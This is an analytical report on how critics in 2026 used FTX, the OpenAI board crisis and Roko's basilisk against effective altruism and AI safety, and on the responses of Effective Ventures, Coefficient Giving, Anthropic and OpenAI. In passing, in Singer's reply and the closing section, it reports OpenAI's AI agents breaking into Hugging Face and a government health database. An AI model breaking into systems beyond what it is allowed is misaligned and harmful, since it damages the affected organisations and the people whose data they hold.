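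Critics who share the community's fear of AI make a complaint that contradicts Sacks's. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead. In an essay in the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy machines. Someone can lose faith in effective altruism for these reasons and become more worried about AI.

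The table shows which episode each critic cites and why. It includes two writers from the years between the FTX collapse and the campaign, and Defector's essay on Roko's basilisk.

| Critic | Date | Episode put forward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New Republic | November 2022 | FTX | To question EA's philosophy |
| Citation Needed | November 2023 | FTX and the OpenAI board crisis | To call Silicon Valley's philosophies a cover for old impulses |
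| Wenar | March 2024 | FTX | To put EA's philosophy "on trial" |
| Sacks | November 2025 | FTX, through its founder | To discredit the money behind AI safety |
| Hegseth | February 2026 | None | To condemn Anthropic's limits on military use |
| Defector | September 2026 | Roko's basilisk | To mock futurists and effective altruists |
| Defense Department and Michael | September 2026 | None | To oppose a slowdown |
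| White House memo | September 2026 | FTX, in passing | To make Amodei look alien to Trump's voters |
| Strom | September 2026 | FTX | To discredit Anthropic |
| Torres | September 2026 | FTX | To warn against new money for EA |
| Gyauch-Lewis | October 2026 | FTX | To criticise Silicon Valley's elite |
| Wang | October 2026 | FTX, through a grant | To allege coordination |
| Williams | November 2026 | None in the main argument | To separate AI safety from the industry |

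Molly White observed in *Effective obfuscation*, published in *Citation Needed*, that many people first heard of effective altruism as Bankman-Fried rose and fell, and that the OpenAI crisis then made the rival "effective accelerationism" better known. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, written for *Wired* in the week of Bankman-Fried's sentencing, Leif Wenar (2024) advised readers who met an effective altruist to ask "how many people they've killed".

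These pieces are not a representative sample, because most are about effective altruism, and its critics have an obvious reason to mention FTX, its worst scandal. Even so, in 2026 critics made surprisingly little use of the OpenAI board crisis. The crisis seems to suit the administration's case better than FTX does, since two directors with EA ties helped to dismiss the head of America's best-known AI company.

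One likely reason is that Altman, the supposed victim of the doomers, was now asking for a slowdown himself. The trial in May had also shifted attention from the directors' beliefs to his honesty. FTX was easier to use because few people dispute that its founder committed a crime, and it had invested in Anthropic, the company Trump's allies most wanted to attack. The basilisk makes people laugh at LessWrong, but it has no such link to a company or a bill.

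### The replies

Singer replied in October that the critics did not understand the movement they were attacking. He defended its record with GiveWell's figures of $1.4 billion directed to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also argued that effective altruists had been right about AI. They had warned ten years earlier that it might not follow its makers' wishes, and OpenAI's agents had now broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health database.

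The record on global health rebuts the memo's jibe about shrimp, but it has no bearing on how fast AI should develop. The argument from the recent break-ins is more relevant, although agents that hack computers are still a long way from causing human extinction. Singer says nothing about Bankman-Fried. That is sensible in a reply to officials who barely mentioned him, but it leaves unanswered Strom and Torres's better question of why anyone should trust the movement's leaders to judge people and money.

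Singer quotes that month's cover of *The Economist* as calling effective altruism "this century's biggest idea", and cites the magazine's article for his claim that most people who know the movement's principles support them. Rethink Priorities' surveys found the same, but among only 1 to 2% of American adults. The cover is better evidence of journalists' views than of public opinion. Four years after FTX collapsed and three after the OpenAI crisis, editors of an establishment magazine thought the movement important enough to lead with, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's prediction of its death.

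Vasant Dhar, a sympathetic reader of Singer's post, wrote that effective altruists who run technology companies confuse most people by alternating between promises of utopia, warnings and self-reproach. His criticism was unrelated to the old scandals. Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists and would dispute the description, but they do build the technology they warn about.

Another objection is that the administration would have attacked the AI safety community even without the three episodes. Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks on EA as a way to discredit worry about AI "before it hardens into legislation". The administration fears that a slowdown would let China catch up and would hurt a stock market that depends on AI companies. It held those views before the campaign against EA. According to Basu, Sacks had built Trump's original AI policy on removing regulation and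 treating China, not catastrophe, as the main threat.

Even without a scandal like Bankman-Fried's, conservative strategists could easily have made effective altruists look remote from the average Republican voter. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, about 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Some effective altruists have also argued for open borders.

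The objection persuasively explains why the administration attacked, but it doesn't fully explain why it named effective altruism. Polls show large majorities worried about AI, so a politician who mocks that worry risks insulting his own voters. A small movement that few of them have heard of is safer to attack, which may be part of the reason. FTX may have made the movement a more attractive target, and it gave allies such as Strom something to write about. Nothing the officials said shows how much FTX influenced them.

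### Lasting distrust or a revived scandal

There are two possible explanations for why critics were still citing these episodes in 2026. The episodes may have lowered many outsiders' opinion of the community, and it stayed low, so hostile references reflect a distrust those people already felt. Or most outsiders may have forgotten the episodes, or never thought much about them, until someone in a political fight needed an example.

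The episodes could still have done harm if the revival account is right. If Strom's article persuades a reader in September 2026 to think less of AI safety, and could not have done so without the FTX collapse, then the collapse caused new damage in 2026. Such damage is harder for the community to repair because critics decide when the subject comes up again.

For politicians, the record of who said what fits revival better. Sacks and Trump's allies had reasons to oppose regulation that were unrelated to FTX. Their attacks followed a contract dispute, a surge of legislation and a public call for a slowdown, and officials seldom mentioned the scandals. Alternatively, officials may have left FTX out because they assumed that "effective altruism" already sounded bad. That assumption would be wrong about the general public, most of whom don't know the term, but it could be right about technology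 investors and political staff.

The evidence for lasting distrust is stronger among people close to the movement. Effective altruists lost faith in their leaders after FTX and hadn't fully recovered it a year later, and some candidates for jobs at CEA were still nervous about the name in 2025, when no campaign was under way. Critics such as White and Wenar also wrote about the subject between the collapse and the attacks of 2025, but their articles appeared during the OpenAI crisis and the sentencing, so the news may explain their timing. Gyauch-Lewis's impression that the movement faded only "briefly" could support either account.

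Several kinds of evidence would separate the two:

- Surveys of officials and technology workers in a quiet year. If they distrusted the community when nobody was campaigning against it, and gave FTX or the board crisis as the reason, that would point to lasting distrust.
- The dates at which critics formed their views. Torres's opposition came before FTX, so the scandal cannot have caused it. A critic who had admired the movement until November 2022 would be evidence on the other side.
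- Countries where AI safety is not a partisan issue. Lasting distrust should exist there too, whereas revival should be mostly American.
- The share of articles about EA or AI safety that mention each episode, month by month.

The share of articles on effective altruism that mention FTX matters more than the number, because the campaign produced a great deal of writing about the movement from every side. Suppose 10 out of 20 articles mention FTX in a quiet month, and 100 out of 200 do so in September 2026. The number has risen tenfold but the share is still 50%, so writers were bringing up FTX all along. If only 2 of the 20 had mentioned it in the quiet month, the share would have risen from 10% to 50%, as the revival account predicts. Someone would also have to read the articles, because Scribner mentions Bankman-Fried as background, while Strom does so to make an accusation.

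No one appears to have counted how often the press mentioned the three episodes. The study of AI coverage by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund ends six months after ChatGPT's release, before the OpenAI crisis, and did not track mentions of FTX. Claims that the press forgot these scandals, or never stopped talking about them, are therefore based on the memories of people who follow the subject closely.

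The two accounts may also become harder to tell apart. Basu reports that people inside the AI companies fear voters will come to see warnings about catastrophe as anti-Trump politics. Politicians revived the FTX scandal for a single campaign, but it will cause lasting distrust if Americans who first heard of effective altruism from its opponents in 2026 remember it as the movement Bankman-Fried belonged to.

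## How organisations responded

By September 2026, when Trump's allies brought up Bankman-Fried, the organisations closest to him had been dealing with his fraud for almost four years. Effective Ventures was the most exposed. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that were the legal home of much of the movement. In November 2022 it housed eleven projects, including CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill and Beckstead were trustees and also held positions at FTX's charitable foundation.

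### Inquiries and repayments

Effective Ventures reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. A month later the Commission opened a formal inquiry into the British charity. The Commission's report, *Charity Inquiry* (May 2024), cleared the trustees of mishandling the crisis. They had set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 they still held from FTX and kept the two trustees who had conflicts of interest out of decisions about the bankruptcy. They had also obtained legal protection from the National Crime Agency in case the money proved to be stolen.

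The Commission was more critical of how the charity was run before the collapse. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to declare conflicts of interest, and it was not always clear whether MacAskill and Beckstead were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed a finding of "no wrongdoing" and quoted the Commission's remark that the trustees had "sought to put these things right", which referred to weaknesses in the charity's governance.

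Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Zach Robinson, chief executive of the American charity, announced the result in *EV updates* (2023). Mintz had conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Robinson published no further details because, he said, they could expose people who had spoken in confidence and weaken the charities' right to keep legal advice private.

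In the same announcement, he disclosed that the two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million and the American one paid the remaining $22.5 million. The estate also pursued other recipients, demanding about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and seeking records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

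Mintz's finding did not address the main criticism of EA's leaders. TIME had reported that they ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty, not that they knew he was stealing. Rebecca Kagan had resigned from Effective Ventures' board in 2023 over how the board and other EA leaders behaved before and after the collapse. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she described the Mintz investigation as narrow and concerned mainly with legal exposure, and called for an external one with public results. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024) listed points on which leaders had said nothing or contradicted credible press reports. One was whether a Slack group of EA leaders had ignored a warning four months before the collapse that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation.

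Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, argued that another investigation would probably fail. New facts would have to come from people who risked lawsuits or public criticism by talking. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and leave out details, and the resulting report would not win back anyone's trust. He added that the legal fees for Mintz's investigation and related work had already exceeded $750,000.

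This is a good argument against expecting a complete account, but a weaker one against asking particular leaders to explain which warnings they received and what they did about them, since they could do that without an investigator. Robinson himself pointed out that individuals were by then free to share what they knew. He was also running CEA, one of the organisations an inquiry would have examined.

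The inquiries reassured the regulator, the Charity Commission, which said it was satisfied with the trustees' actions and that the charity was "on a surer footing for the future". There is no sign that Mintz's finding reassured effective altruists. The survey of 398 community members opened in December 2023, the month of Robinson's announcement, and found slightly less trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy than a year before. It also found that 46% wanted the community to change more than it had in response to FTX, while 26% disagreed. The survey was too early to capture any effect of the Commission's report.

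### New rules and the break-up of Effective Ventures

According to Robinson, the charities' projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million before November 2022, but neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer boards made the decisions. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022. Some projects had already spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but never delivered, so they were using funds that nobody had assigned to them.

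Both Effective Ventures charities appointed chief executives within three months of FTX's collapse, and later hired more lawyers and experienced finance staff. Board members must now disclose any conflict of interest whenever they vote. The charities also began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000.

Robinson doubts that the new donor checks would have exposed FTX. They rely mainly on a database of legal cases and reported misconduct, and he thinks detecting the fraud would have taken at least an expert financial audit. But Effective Ventures also became more willing to refuse money because of a donor's character, even without proof of a crime. This change addresses the best-known mistake of EA's leaders, which was not acting on warnings about Bankman-Fried's character that former Alameda executives gave in 2018.

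By October 2024 new people held every seat on both boards. The call for an independent investigation criticised leaders for presenting this turnover as "institutional reform" when Kagan had resigned in protest. The objection is fair, because most of the reasons Robinson lists for the departures have little to do with holding anyone responsible. They include disagreement with EA's leaders, burnout, a misconduct claim and trustees being unable to take part in FTX business. The members of *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, a smaller effort, similarly called themselves the "EA reform taskforce" at first and later admitted that the name made their work sound more official and thorough than it was.

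The biggest change was the decision, announced in December 2023, to break up Effective Ventures and make every project independent within about two years. While the projects shared a legal structure, a lawsuit over one project's FTX grant could threaten the others' money. Some projects also preferred to promote effective altruism openly, while others used no EA branding and gained nothing from defending the movement. Kagan, despite her other criticisms, supported the break-up and the repayment. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures to shut down in the UK* reported that the charity was also selling Wytham Abbey, the Oxfordshire mansion that critics such as Torres hold against the movement, and would give the proceeds to "high-impact charities".

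Separating the organisations limits their legal exposure to one another's scandals. It probably protects their reputations less, because they still share donors, staff and ideas. Robinson reports that other organisations kept asking to join Effective Ventures even during the crisis. They evidently still trusted it or badly needed its services, but they were already close to the movement.

### The lawyers' advice to stay silent

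In the first weeks after the collapse, staff and board members of the Effective Ventures charities needed central approval for any public comment on FTX. By February 2023 the rule covered only comments on the charities' legal structure and their relationship with FTX. The charities' lawyers had repeatedly warned that lawyers for the FTX estate could use a careless statement against them. At first, the charities' leaders also lacked basic facts, including how much of FTX's money the charities held.

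The policy partly explains why MacAskill said so little after his first response in November 2022. He tried many times to post something, but the charities' lawyers strongly advised against it. He finally discussed FTX at length in April 2024, in podcast interviews with Sam Harris and Spencer Greenberg and in a post on the EA Forum. By then he thought the fraud looked more like the unreflective dishonesty of many white-collar criminals than a utilitarian calculation. Bankman-Fried had already been tried and sentenced, and journalists had long since settled on their own explanations.

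Members resented the silence. Robinson acknowledges that some felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed", and that people suspected leaders of hiding information. Even routine questions could go unanswered for a long time. A reader of *EV updates* asked whether Effective Ventures would continue to exist after the break-up and was "surprised and disappointed" to get no response. The eventual answer was that nobody knew yet whether it would.

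Robinson concludes that the policy "contributed to a loss of trust in prominent EA figures and institutions", but he is unsure whether it was a mistake. When executives pressed the lawyers for their reasons, the advice often turned out to be broader than necessary. The executives kept putting off a full review because other work seemed more urgent and they underestimated how long the legal proceedings would last. Some staff stayed quiet even after the rules changed, because they were afraid or had not understood the change.

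Effective Ventures' silence brought no clear benefit in the settlement, since its charities repaid everything they had received from FTX in 2022. It may have prevented larger claims or other lawsuits, but there is no way to count these. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the basilisk and the OpenAI directors' refusal to explain themselves also left other people to describe what had happened. Of the three, Effective Ventures had the most concrete excuse for silence, because it faced a legal opponent with a claim on its money.

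### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy explained its change of name to Coefficient Giving without mentioning effective altruism or FTX. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it had spent most of its history working for Moskovitz and Tuna and now wanted to attract other donors, many of whom assumed it served only the couple. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" had also become awkward, because staff no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, as they had in the early years. Its leaders began considering a new name in February 2025 and hired an agency to find one.

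Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Vox that the organisation's change of name was not meant to solve a problem. Vox nevertheless called the organisation "inescapably associated" with effective altruism in *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). Ten months later, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits". He still supported the movement's goal and said that Coefficient funded much of its infrastructure, but added that many of his staff came from outside the movement.

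Berger's later remarks don't prove that the official reasons were a pretext. Coefficient did turn its programmes into funds that several donors can join, and FTX had failed three years before the change. Coefficient also kept paying for EA's conferences and community groups, which an organisation that wanted to escape its past would have had little reason to do. But its leaders knew about the baggage, and the new name also helped by making the organisation easier to present to strangers.

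There is also no good evidence that the new name increased trust. Donations from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna were already growing before the name change. They exceeded $100 million in 2024, and the figure had more than doubled by the time Open Philanthropy announced its new name in November 2025. Journalists also still connected the organisation with EA. In September 2026, Scribner introduced Coefficient as an "EA-linked organization" and gave its former name.

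### The dispute over keeping the effective altruism label

Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism more than Berger has. In a March 2025 *Wired* article, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not "a theme of the organization".

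Many effective altruists found this hard to believe. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025), whose title borrows the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman, lists the connections. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and Askell the 67th. Amodei had also shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano while advising Open Philanthropy. The post accepts that Anthropic's leaders don't have to call themselves effective altruists. It argues that their evasive answer to a question anyone could check made them harder to trust on more important matters.

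An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations were misleading on their own, and that it is very hard for people to look good when a journalist searches their past for hypocrisy. The employee identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. Daniela Amodei has since given a better answer, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. Some forum members thought this was more accurate, while others thought it was only better public relations.

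*EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* (2025), an essay on the EA Forum, extends the criticism to everyone who began calling themselves "EA adjacent" after November 2022. It objects to dodging direct questions about ties to EA, since anyone who asks probably knows the answer, but not to dropping the label or talking about AI safety without it. It suggests that someone at Anthropic could say they had been involved in EA for several years, still sympathised with its core ideas and saw their present work as separate. The essay attributes the evasiveness to shock, because the movement had lost more than half of its expected funding in two or three days and its members came to believe that outsiders thought about the scandal as much as they did.

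Commenters suggested motives other than reputation for avoiding the effective altruism (EA) name. One had stopped identifying with EA before FTX failed, out of disappointment with EA's leaders, and suspected that others felt the same after learning how much those leaders had known about Bankman-Fried. Another pointed out that Anthropic has bet on building advanced AI, while many effective altruists doubt that anyone can do so safely. Someone who disagrees with them about this has a good reason not to use the name, whatever its reputation.

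Some people wanted to rename effective altruism before FTX collapsed. *Thoughts on EA rebranding* argues that calling one's own altruism "effective" implies that everyone else's is not. It also notes that the *Financial Times* was hostile to effective altruism even before the collapse, but wrote respectfully about Melinda Gates's similar work.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has kept the name "effective altruism" and promotes it. One argument for this is that organisations that drop the name still benefit from the community's money and recruits. If everyone with a good reputation drops it, people will associate it even more with Bankman-Fried, which will hurt those who keep it. CEA's recent growth is only weak evidence that keeping the name has won over outsiders.

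Many AI safety groups use no EA branding. For some, this accurately reflects what they are, but critics can still present it as concealment. When Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that METR should monitor AI companies from the inside, the *New York Post* article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) contrasted METR's claim to be independent with its roots in effective altruism and brought up Bankman-Fried. After Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) described some of the company's newly rich employees as effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

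Dropping the effective altruism (EA) label therefore seems to help least with the audiences that dislike it most. Hostile journalists and officials know the label well and can also look up grants, marriages and former jobs. Hegseth accused Anthropic of effective altruism in February 2026, eleven months after its president had called the term outdated. Dropping the label also makes little difference to the general public, who barely know it. A new name may do more for people in between, such as a job applicant or donor with a vaguely bad impression of EA, though nobody has published a test of this. Organisations have more reason to avoid evasive answers than to keep the label, because they can choose another name and still answer questions about their history.

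### OpenAI's oversight since 2023

OpenAI responded to its board crisis by replacing most of the board and adding formal checks. In March 2024, when it published its summary of WilmerHale's findings, Altman regained his seat and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the board that July.

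In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee that included Altman. He left it in September, when it became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a model's release until its members were satisfied that the model was safe.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing its for-profit arm from the non-profit's control and turning it into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge. When the restructuring took effect that October, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The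 attorneys general also required the safety committee to remain part of the foundation, with the power to halt a release.

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation can still remove the company's chief executive, as the board did in November 2023. But at the time of the restructuring, all of the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Christiano, a critic of the company's handling of risk, joined in September 2026.

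Investors' renewed confidence in OpenAI did not depend on stronger oversight. They put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024, reportedly on terms that let them reclaim the money if it did not end the non-profit's control within two years. The attorneys general were more cautious and wanted binding commitments. Leike's and Campbell's criticisms concerned the period after the new directors took over, which suggests that the changes did not restore trust among safety researchers. Christiano's willingness to serve is some evidence to the contrary.

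OpenAI seems to trust at least part of the AI safety community. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the breach, as Smith reported. OpenAI did so despite Redwood's ties to Coefficient, Toner's former employer, which helped to start Redwood and gave it $36 million in November 2025.
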